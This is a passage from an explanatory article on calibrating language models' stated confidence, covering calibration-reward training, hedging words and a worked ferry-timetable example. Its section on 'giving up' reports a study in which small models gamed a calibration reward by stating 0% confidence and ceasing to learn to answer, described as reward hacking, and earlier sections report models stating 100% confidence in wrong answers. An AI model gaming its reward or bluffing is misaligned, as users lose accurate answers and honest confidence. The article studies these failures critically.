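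Many developers now also train models on questions with known answers, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the confidence that models state in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the task resembles a search that misses a page needed for the answer.

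Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers asked the trained model for its confidence, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers. As shown earlier, an overconfident model reaches that ceiling by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so readers couldn't use its stated confidence to judge which answers to doubt.

On six other sets of questions, the model became surer but barely more accurate. Accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.9%, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again the ceiling.

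The reward didn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so stating 100% earned nothing extra and a confident error scored the same as a hesitant one. It isn't clear why that was enough to push confidence to the top of the scale, but Xuan and colleagues saw confidence in wrong answers rise in the same way when they trained a search model for accuracy alone.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ from 0 to 1, and receives

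$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, stating $q = p$ gives the highest average reward. At a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.20. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the ferry example, the average reward is 0.48 for "no" at 69%, 0.10 for "yes" at a calibrated 31%, and −0.31 for "yes" at 95%.

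This reward is closely related to the exam with a penalty. Multiplying that exam's points by $2(1-t)$ leaves its incentives unchanged, but a right answer now earns $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one costs $2t$. Suppose a model sits the exam at every threshold from 0 to 1, answering whenever $t$ is below its stated confidence $q$ and abstaining otherwise. Its average score is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

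These are the two values of $z - (q-z)^2$. The RLCR reward therefore grades the model at all thresholds at once, with no need to choose one. Stating 0% amounts to abstaining at every threshold.

The point for correctness matters. If training rewarded the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but it has no upper limit on its penalties. With that score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer earns on average

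$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A model that was 60% sure would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0%, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score avoids this if the correctness point has enough weight.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The third row adds a second model, trained separately to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

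| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. It also improved discrimination, which lowering every confidence score by the same amount would not have done. It still did best on unfamiliar questions, but its expected calibration error of 0.21 was high. On some of these questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%, as if it had given "yes" 70% on one run and "no" 60% on the next.

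Changing the reward improved calibration much more than prompting the model to reflect. When the researchers prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

### When giving up costs nothing

Xuan and colleagues found that models that search were usually less accurate when trained with the RLCR reward than when rewarded only for correctness. They tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of questions, and accuracy was lower with RLCR in eight of the nine comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3% with RLCR and 43.1% with correctness-only training.

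They trace the problem to answers stated at 0% confidence. Such an answer earns zero under RLCR, whether right or wrong. The training method makes several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt states 0%, the right ones score no higher than the wrong ones, so the model learns nothing from them.

The average reward of $p^2$ makes it even harder for a model to learn to answer hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% gains only 0.03, compared with 0.10 when only correctness counts. A weak model can therefore gain little by improving on these questions, and it avoids any loss by stating 0% confidence. This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible behaviour, not how easy it is to reach through training.

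Xuan and colleagues call the result reward hacking, but it could be better for a reader like the ferry passenger. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions, the 3B model got 21.2% right after RLCR training, against 34.8% after correctness-only training. But its Brier score improved from 0.587 to 0.027. An error at 100% confidence adds a full point to the total before averaging, so fewer than three answers in a hundred can have been errors made with full confidence. The model got about 14 fewer answers right in every hundred, but its confidence was low on nearly all of the wrong ones.

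### The margin-separated reward

To restore the incentive to be right, Xuan and colleagues propose a reward that always scores right answers above wrong ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns at least 1, even at 0% confidence, and a wrong one earns at most 0. The main experiments set both weights to 0.5. When the weights have the same value $\beta$, the formula simplifies to

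$$R = z + \beta\bigl[z - (q-z)^2\bigr]$$

This is the plain correctness reward plus $\beta$ times the RLCR reward. It makes guessing worthwhile again, since even a guess stated with 0% confidence earns $p$ on average, but bluffing still loses points. A chatbot trained on this reward would try to answer every question and rely on the stated confidence to warn the reader.

The researchers also tested a simpler fix, which keeps the RLCR formula but gives the Brier term a weight of 1/3. They report that the margin-separated reward did better, and conclude that strict separation is essential. But with both weights at 0.5, the two rewards are the same apart from a constant factor:

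$$z + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z - (q-z)^2\bigr] = \tfrac{3}{2}\Bigl[z - \tfrac{1}{3}(q-z)^2\Bigr]$$

The training method divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, so the factor of 3/2 drops out. The only remaining difference is the relative weight of the separate penalty for badly formatted output. The comparison is therefore not evidence for the new reward. The two nearly identical training runs still differed by up to 4 points of accuracy and 0.04 of ECE, which gives a rough idea of how much such runs can vary.

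Unequal weights distort the confidence that pays best. Setting the derivative of the average reward to zero gives

$$q^* = \frac{p\,\beta_1}{p\,\beta_1 + (1-p)\,\beta_2}$$

which equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. At a 60% chance of being right, weights of 1 and 0.5 make it best to state 75%, while weights of 0.5 and 1 make it best to state 43%. In log odds, the distortion is a constant shift of $\ln(\beta_1/\beta_2)$. Platt scaling could undo that shift afterwards, but users who saw the raw number would get a biased one.

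Tests of different weights on Qwen2.5-3B partly match the algebra. On SimpleQA-verified, ECE was 0.192 with equal weights, 0.158 and 0.183 when errors carried more weight, and 0.227 and 0.264 when they carried less. Extra weight on errors probably helped because it lowered the model's confidence, which was still too high on these questions. The two sets of questions used in training show no such pattern, and a model that was not already overconfident would become underconfident.

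### Results with live web search

Xuan and colleagues trained the models to search the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on SimpleQA-verified with live web results. The first figure in each pair is for correctness-only training, and the second is for the margin-separated reward.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
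| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% → 85.0% | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% → 71.0% | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.0% → 83.6% | 0.107 → 0.070 | 0.732 → 0.803 |

Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell for all four models with almost no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging because the live web is so different from an old encyclopedia. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved for only two models. Qwen3-4B's average confidence matched its accuracy much better than before, but its confidence score became a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

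Very hard questions can make calibration look better than it is. On WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information by moving through websites, training cut the 3B model's ECE from 0.868 to 0.033. But the trained model got only 3.0% of the questions right, so stating 0% confidence for every answer would have given an ECE of 0.030. Its low confidence was justified, but its AUROC was 0.498, about chance, which means its confidence didn't separate its few right answers from the wrong ones.

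In one published example, two models were asked when Bombay became Mumbai, and the answer key listed 1995. One retrieved passage dated the official change to November 1995, and another dated the renaming to 6 March 1996. The model trained for correctness answered 6 March 1996 with 100% confidence. The model trained with the new reward searched a second time and gave the same date with 0% confidence.

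The second response is much better than the first, but 0% is the wrong tone for an answer that one of the passages supports. Other results suggest that the 3B model often stated extreme confidence levels like this. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.303 on Natural Questions, and the two measures are equal when a model states only 0% or 100%. The expected reward is highest when a model states 60% for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, but that doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn to use the middle of the scale.

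### Teaching a model rules about its sources

RLCR and the margin-separated reward don't tell the model how to treat conflicting or useless pages. Liu and colleagues, whose tests showed how unhelpful passages raise confidence, wrote three rules for this:

- If retrieved passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given from memory.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should respond as if they were absent.
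- If no passage helps, it should answer from memory.

They then used the rules to produce training examples. Each HotpotQA question came with three passages that conflicted, agreed or didn't help. The model judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages together pointed to one answer, then gave its own answer and a confidence score. It made several attempts at each question. The researchers discarded attempts in which it misjudged the passages or broke the rules, then kept the one whose confidence best matched the outcome. About 2,000 examples remained. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on examples like these.

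Averaged over the four models and four sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Liu and colleagues report this in their abstract as a 10.9% improvement, but 10.9 is the absolute fall in percentage points, and the relative fall is 27%. No model's average fell below 0.26, and they cite ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. In a separate test with a standard retriever, average ECE fell by a relative 39%.

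The written judgements seem to have mattered, since training on the same answers and confidence scores without them left average ECE at 0.406, no better than no training. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, lowered it to 0.350, about half of the full improvement, so a developer who can't retrain a model could still get some of the benefit.

The way examples were selected may have limited the gains. Keeping the attempt whose confidence best matches the outcome favours 100% confidence for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. If a model is right on six attempts in ten, the example kept may well be a right answer with 100% confidence, which teaches the model to be overconfident.

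### Why memory is a poor referee for recent facts

The rule about irrelevant passages agrees with Bayes' rule. The rule about conflicts agrees with it only when the opposing pages are equally strong evidence. If one page deserves more weight, going back to memory ignores that difference.

The undated ferry timetable and the recent article disagree, so under the rule the model answers from memory. Suppose it read the operator's timetable during training two years ago and would answer "yes" from memory with 95% confidence. At the rate of change assumed earlier, a timetable that old has only a 64% chance of still being right, even before considering the article. The memory may also come from the same timetable as the page, which would make it a third copy of one source. Following the rule gives "yes" at 95%, while weighing the pages by date and origin gives "yes" at 31%.

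Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a way to avoid overconfidence when the evidence is unreliable, not to correct the answer. This works if the model is less confident answering from memory than after reading the pages, which is plausible for an obscure question. It fails when the model confidently remembers an outdated fact. Kale's tests showed how unreliable memory can be when facts have changed.

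The rule is reasonable for settled history, where a false page is more likely than a change in the facts. The four sets of test questions mostly concern settled facts, and their passages come from Wikipedia or were written for the experiment, so they don't show how well the rule works when facts have changed recently. In those cases, the chatbot would do better to compare the pages' dates and origins, lower its confidence and mention the conflict.

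### A large drop in calibration error, and what it leaves out

Guo and colleagues (2026) report the largest improvement. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward in another notation. On five sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of wrong answers stated at more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 24.5% to 27.4%.

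Rescaling the untrained model's scores helped less. The best rescaling method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.166 but left 53.4% of wrong answers above 50% confidence. Training the model on examples of confidence labels, instead of with rewards, nearly removed the confident errors, but exact matches fell to between 21.1% and 22.4%.

In the paper's other tables, the same kind of training lowers ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, from 0.408 to 0.119, and from 0.647 to 0.133. These are all large improvements, but 0.036 is the best result.

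The trained model was also too modest on easy questions. On TriviaQA, it got 68.4% right, with an average confidence of 54.5% in its right answers and 32.9% in its wrong ones. Its overall average was therefore

$$0.684 \times 0.545 + 0.316 \times 0.329 \approx 0.48$$

which is 20 points below its accuracy. Before training, ECE on the same questions was 0.242, and the errors were mostly overconfident. The training had replaced one kind of miscalibration with another of nearly the same size. A search chatbot with this problem would hedge things it knows well, and readers might learn to ignore its hedges.

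In a second experiment, the model learned to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 without it. Using the marker therefore pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

This is a simple way to give a hedge a definite meaning. After training, roughly 82% of wrong answers and about 36% of right ones had the marker. (The paper reports the first figure as 58.70% of wrong answers, but its totals show that this is a share of all answers.) The marker therefore separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. It would also be missing from the ferry answer "no" at 69%, which still needs a hedge.

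Guo and colleagues had the model answer from memory first and search only if its confidence score was low. It searched for 48.1% of the questions and gave an exact match on 41.6%, compared with 28.4% for a baseline that always searched. But the calibration results appear to cover only answers from memory. They don't show whether confidence stays calibrated after the model has read a persuasive but outdated page, which is the harder problem for a search chatbot.

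### What remains untested in deployed products

None of these experiments used a deployed chatbot. The trained models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may learn graded confidence more easily. They may also have less overconfidence to remove, as suggested by the smaller effect of search on the 72-billion-parameter model.

All four methods need questions with known answers, because the reward or filter depends on whether the model's answer is correct. This suits short factual questions. It is much harder to do for an answer with a dozen claims, because an answer key rarely exists. For a question about next Sunday's ferry, the key would also go out of date.

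A commercial chatbot usually goes through preference training as well. If raters still favour confident-sounding answers, that training could undo some of the improvement from a calibration reward. These papers don't test the two together, so a developer would have to measure calibration again after every stage.

The rewards also apply to a number or a marker, not to the sentence the passenger reads. A model could write "The 18:40 runs on Sundays" followed by 31% and still be rewarded for honest confidence. If the product then hides the number, as most chat interfaces do, the passenger sees only the flat sentence.

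## Turning a confidence estimate into words

If the product doesn't display the confidence estimate, the chatbot's answer has to convey it. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, the 18:40 has a 31% chance of running this Sunday. The chatbot could state that number, say the 18:40 "probably" won't run, offer an opinion ("I don't think it runs") or describe the evidence, but each option leaves out some information.

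### Numbers, probability words, opinions and evidence

"There is a 69% chance that it isn't running" lets the passenger weigh the doubt against a cold night on the pier. But it gives no reason for the doubt, and it looks more exact than it is, because the figure rests on assumed reliabilities for the two pages. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners take round numbers as approximate and unrounded ones as precise, so "about 70%" would be less misleading. They also cite research in which people preferred to give their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers.

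"It probably isn't running" reads more naturally than a numerical estimate but is vaguer. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) cites earlier research that found people as a group broadly agree on which probabilities words like "probably" stand for. Individuals still differ, and no word has an obvious cut-off. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* (van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke, 2022) describes usage as graded, with each word centred on a typical range.

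Context also changes how readers interpret words like "possible". In research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two were equally common. "You could possibly be stranded overnight" may therefore sound likelier than "the café could possibly be shut", even if the chatbot assigns both the same probability.

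"I don't think it runs" presents the doubt as the chatbot's own. Ulmer and colleagues report that people find "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. A first-person hedge is reasonable when the chatbot may have misread something, but when two pages disagree, it hides the disagreement by sounding like a personal opinion.

A chatbot can also describe the evidence: "The operator's undated timetable lists the 18:40, but a recent article reports a winter suspension." This gives the passenger two facts to check and a good idea of whom to call. But the passenger still has to weigh the two sources, and may assume that one on each side means even odds. Adding "probably not" makes it clear that the 18:40 is unlikely to run.

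### Whether "likely" means 80% or 65%

A probability word works only if writer and reader attach similar numbers to it. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% probability while a human reader assumes about 65%. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* identifies the underlying study, published in *npj Complexity*. Its preprint is *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024).

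The researchers gave models a sentence such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that "they" would launch first. They repeated this with 17 probability expressions in 15 short sentences and compared the results with an earlier survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median for "likely" differed from the human median by 15 percentage points, which matches Kejriwal's example. The gap was 10 points for "probable" and for "unlikely", and zero for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

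The experiment measured how a model interprets "likely" when reading it, so the description in Kejriwal's article of how a model uses the word is an inference. It's plausible, but a model could interpret a word one way when reading and use it another way when writing.

The question also called for the model's own prediction, so its prior estimate of the event may have affected the number. Several of the sentences describe unsurprising events, such as a museum getting crowded on weekends or a film festival drawing a large audience. A model could answer 80% for the museum because weekend crowds are common, even if it doesn't interpret "likely" as 80%.

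If the example holds for writing, a calibrated chatbot that writes "likely" when it is 80% confident would leave its readers only 65% confident, which is too doubtful. If the chatbot is overconfident, this misunderstanding would cancel part of its error.

In a different task, Tang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 chose words to express a probability. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next one was to measure below 99. Twelve of the 20 did, so the probability is around 60%. GPT-4 had to pick a phrase from a list running from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It beat chance on all four measures of consistency, but its near-perfect score on one came from choosing the same phrase for questions with different probabilities. It scored much lower on a stricter measure that did not give credit for this.

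Translation can shift the numbers much more. For "we doubt", GPT-4's median differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65. A chatbot that reads a page in one language and answers in another could badly distort a hedge even if it translates every word correctly.

These are old models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a newer test that uses eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and human norms for comparison. It also checks whether a model converts words to numbers and numbers to words consistently, which is closer to what a chatbot needs when it writes.

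### Choosing hedges from a lexicon

A developer can also avoid leaving the choice of words to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that changes only the tone of a finished answer. It retrieves hedging phrases from a stored list and doesn't search the web.

It starts by representing confidence as a distribution instead of a single number. The researchers use a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

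$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \alpha+\beta$$

The mean of the beta distribution is the confidence level, and a higher concentration gives a narrower spread around it. One way to get the parameters is to sample 20 answers and group them by meaning. The size of the largest group is $\alpha$, and the number of remaining answers is $\beta$. For the ferry question, 14 "yes" answers and 6 "no" answers give Beta(14, 6), which has a mean of 0.70.

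Next, Platt scaling corrects the mean and leaves the concentration unchanged at 20. The invented correction used earlier, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, lowers the mean from 0.70 to 0.36. The new parameters are $0.36 \times 20 = 7.2$ and $0.64 \times 20 = 12.8$.

The system then looks for phrases whose confidence ratings have a similar distribution. To build the lexicon of phrases, the researchers had a language model insert each one into 20 neutral sentences, such as "The neighbour is home". Three other models each rated how confident every sentence sounded three times, giving up to 180 ratings per phrase. The phrases range from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". For each answer, the system shortlists the 30 phrases with mean ratings closest to the target's mean, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are closest to the target.

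Finally, an editing model rewrites the original answer to match the confidence expressed in the five phrases. The flat "yes" might become "It's doubtful that the 18:40 runs on Sundays".

The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The table compares the original answers with two alternatives: prompting the model to hedge when it is unsure, and the lexicon method with confidence estimated by repeated sampling. The figures are averages over the five models, and the ECE used is a version adapted to distributions.

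| Questions | ECE: original | ECE: prompt to hedge | ECE: lexicon | AUROC: original | AUROC: prompt to hedge | AUROC: lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading a passage) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Prompting models to hedge barely helped, except on MMLU, where most of the average gain came from one model, Gemma-4-31B. The lexicon method cut calibration error by 45% to 59%. It also improved AUROC, but only to 0.59 to 0.66, so the wording still separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly.

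The comparison somewhat favours the lexicon method, because the researchers fitted its correction on the first 30% of each set of questions, with the answers marked, but did not fit the prompt to any marked answers. When they fitted the correction on MMLU and used it on SQuAD 2.0, calibration error fell by 31% instead of 59%.

The lexicon seems to matter. When Yeh and colleagues left it out and gave the editing model only the Beta parameters, the wording followed the target confidence much less closely.

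A bigger problem is that no humans read the rewritten answers. The three models that rated the phrases also judged how confident the final answers sounded, so the method was partly fitted to the models that evaluated it. Their ratings correlated well with human ratings on a separate benchmark (0.85), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the judges' instructions included human ratings of hedging phrases from that same benchmark.

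The method would also have trouble with the ferry. At 36%, "no" is the better answer, but the editing model is instructed to preserve the original meaning, so it can only produce a very doubtful "yes". The hedge may also convey the amount of doubt but not mention the local article that caused it.

### How researchers score faithfulness

With or without a lexicon, someone has to check whether the wording reflects the model's internal confidence. Later measures follow the faithfulness score from the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues.

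Their way of measuring internal confidence assumed that repeated answers contain the same assertions in the same order, which long answers rarely do. MetaFaith, a 2025 study, went sentence by sentence instead. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use the same procedure. They sample $K$ more responses, and a judge model checks whether each response $R_k$ contradicts the sentence $s$:

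$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of responses } R_k \text{ that contradict } s}{K}$$

If 6 of 20 further responses contradict the sentence "The 18:40 runs on Sundays", its confidence estimate is 0.70. The score compares this estimate with how decisive the sentence would sound to a human reader.

A response that omits a detail doesn't contradict it. Suppose one answer says the crossing takes 25 minutes, and none of the other 20 mentions the crossing time. The formula gives that sentence a confidence of 1, even if the model made it up. A faithfulness score built on this measure would then reward the model for stating the detail without hedging.

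Yeh and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for something else. Their "faithfulness divergence" measures how far a reader's belief would have to move once the truth came out:

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\,\text{KL}(S^{*}\,\|\,S)$$

Here $S$ is the Beta distribution before we know whether the answer is right, $S^{*}$ is the distribution after adding one right or wrong outcome, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between them. For Beta(14, 6), FD is about 1.1 if the answer is wrong and 0.2 if it is right. Because the score depends on whether the answer was right, it is a poor measure of whether the words match the model's internal confidence.

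### Whether models follow their own usage

Readers could still learn to interpret a chatbot that fails these tests if it used hedges consistently, for example by always writing "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 90%. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether they were this consistent. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it.

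The table shows five of the models. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Rank agreement is 1 if the hedges have the same order of confidence on every set of questions, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Variation of one hedge between question sets | Variation between hedges within a set | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
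| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In 12 of the 13 models, the confidence behind a hedge such as "probably" changed more when the questions moved to another subject than when the model used a different hedge, such as "perhaps", within the same set of questions.

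The rank agreement looks much better, at 0.68 or higher for 11 of the models, but that figure counts sentences without a hedge as a category. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, agreement fell sharply for most models, which means that much of the agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. That difference is useful to a reader, though the choice between "likely" and "possibly" seems much less useful.

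For several models, the same hedge also reflected higher confidence on question sets that the model answered more accurately. "Probably" may therefore reflect lower confidence in an answer about a small ferry operator than in one about a capital city, and the reader cannot tell.

The researchers also tried the prompt from MetaFaith, which tells a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brings hedges closer to human usage. But in all four models they tested, the hedges became harder to tell apart by internal confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation between hedges fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

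The study covers questions answered without live search and counts only sentences with one hedge. Within those limits, its finding is a serious problem for any product that lets the model choose its own hedges. A fixed lexicon would at least keep each word's meaning the same across subjects, provided the underlying confidence estimate is accurate.

### The case for imitating people

Ulmer and colleagues argue that chatbots should communicate uncertainty the way people do, an approach they call "anthropomimetic" uncertainty. Readers already know how to interpret another person's hedges, and individuals tend to hedge consistently, so users would need no instructions to interpret a chatbot that did the same. The researchers also want chatbots to adapt to the user, since two people may act differently on the same hedge, and to choose between words and numbers according to the situation.

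Little current research covers hedges that fit naturally into an answer. In one review of 40 papers, only 16% considered them, while 61% had models express confidence as numbers.

One difficulty is that people hedge for reasons unrelated to probability. "You might have misread the timetable" may come from someone who is certain but polite. People also hedge more with a manager or a teacher. A model trained on human writing can pick up these habits along with the useful ones. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions but different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. Both the form of the hedges and their calibration changed with the role.

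Adapting to the user can also conflict with consistency. If a chatbot is 69% confident and writes "probably" to a relaxed passenger but "possibly" to an anxious one, the two can't reliably compare their answers. It would be safer to keep the probability words fixed and adapt the advice, for example by suggesting an earlier ferry to someone who can't risk a night away.

A humanlike tone may itself mislead people. A person who says "I'm fairly sure" is usually drawing on some experience and risking their reputation. Ulmer and colleagues accept that people will treat chatbots as somewhat human, but say they don't want to encourage it. Their argument is strongest for consistency and much weaker for politeness and deference, which a chatbot could drop without losing any information.

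### Putting the hedge on the doubtful claim

A well-chosen hedge helps little if it is in the wrong place. Take an answer with three claims: the timetable lists the 18:40 (estimated at 99%), a local paper reports a suspension (99%), and the ferry isn't running (69%). Suppose readers take an unhedged claim as 95% certain, a general warning ("I may be wrong about some of this") lowers that to 80% for every claim, and readers take "probably" to mean 65%, like "likely" in Kejriwal's example.

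| Wording | Perceived confidence in the two reports | Perceived confidence that the ferry isn't running | Average gap from the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 95% | 95% | 0.11 |
| General warning | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| "Probably" on the last claim | 95% | 65% | 0.04 |

With these numbers, the general warning is worse than no hedge, because it casts doubt on two facts that the passenger could rely on. Making the warning stronger or weaker wouldn't fix this, because the average gap can't fall below 0.10 if all three claims sound equally certain.

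"Probably" at the start of a long sentence can seem to apply to everything after it. Placing the word next to the uncertain claim limits the doubt to that claim, as in "The ferry, which the operator's timetable lists, probably isn't running."

### Doubt about the world, the sources or the reading

The ferry question could involve several kinds of doubt, each with its own remedy:

- Nobody may know the answer yet. If a storm is forecast, Sunday's sailing could depend on the wind, and rereading the timetable won't help. "The 18:40 may be cancelled if the wind picks up" tells the passenger to check again on the day.
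- The sources may be poor or contradictory. "The timetable has no date, and a recent article reports a suspension" points to a call to the operator.
- The chatbot may have misread a good source. If the timetable is a blurry scan with a symbol next to the 18:40, "I couldn't read the footnote for this sailing" tells the passenger to open the page and look.

"I'm not sure" would be true in each of these cases, but it wouldn't help the passenger decide what to do next. The chatbot should name a cause for its uncertainty only if it has evidence of one, such as a missing date or an unreadable footnote. Ulmer and colleagues warn that formal methods for separating uncertainty by cause are often unreliable in practice, so an explanation generated to fit a low confidence score could easily be wrong.

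### Three answers to the ferry question

An overconfident answer, with a link to the operator's timetable, would be:

> Yes, the 18:40 ferry runs on Sundays.

The passenger would probably take this as about 95% certain, but the confidence estimate was 31%. The link makes this worse because the page does list the sailing. The answer also leaves out the season, so nothing prompts a passenger who knows that winter services differ to ask which season it applies to.

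Simply adding caution gives something like this:

> The operator may offer an 18:40 ferry, and it might run on Sundays, but schedules can change. Official sources should have the latest times.

None of this answer's many hedges reflects what the search found. It casts doubt on whether the operator lists an 18:40, which the chatbot could confirm by rereading the page. It doesn't mention the suspension, and it sends the passenger to "official sources", which here means the undated timetable that caused the problem.

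A well-matched answer puts the likely outcome first and the reasons after it:

> The Sunday 18:40 probably isn't running this winter. A local paper recently reported that the operator has suspended its winter sailings. The operator's timetable still lists the 18:40, but it is undated and may be older than the suspension. I suggest calling the operator before you set out.

"Probably not" replaces "yes" because the estimated probability of "no" is 69%, which is too low for "almost certainly not". The sentences about the article and the timetable have no hedges because the contents of those pages aren't in doubt. The answer includes "may be older" because the date when the operator posted the timetable is unknown.

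The revised answer omits the blog because it only repeats the timetable. The last sentence replaces the general warning with a specific check, directing the passenger to someone who can say whether the ferry is running. If the search had returned only the timetable, the answer would have to change again, because the chatbot would have no report of a suspension to mention and the missing date would be the only visible reason for doubt.

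## How people read a confident tone

A passenger who reads "The Sunday 18:40 probably isn't running this winter" still has to decide how much to rely on it. People make the same decision about each other's claims, and they tend to believe whoever sounds surer. This often works well between people, but a chatbot's tone can be a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Why an assured tone persuades people

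People tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested it on pairs of students, who earned the most money if both chose the right option. In one experiment, the pairs had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One student's target clearly matched one of the shapes, while the other's was midway between them. After talking, both students chose the better-informed student's answer in 86% of trials and the other student's in 8%. In a harder task with faces, the figures were 61% and 32%.

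The 86% figure overstates the effect of persuasion, because in a pilot study people with the poorer evidence picked the right shape 53% of the time on their own. The experiment also varied the students' evidence rather than their tone, so some may have persuaded their partners with reasons. But it's hard to argue about the size of a shape, and the students with better evidence reported more confidence.

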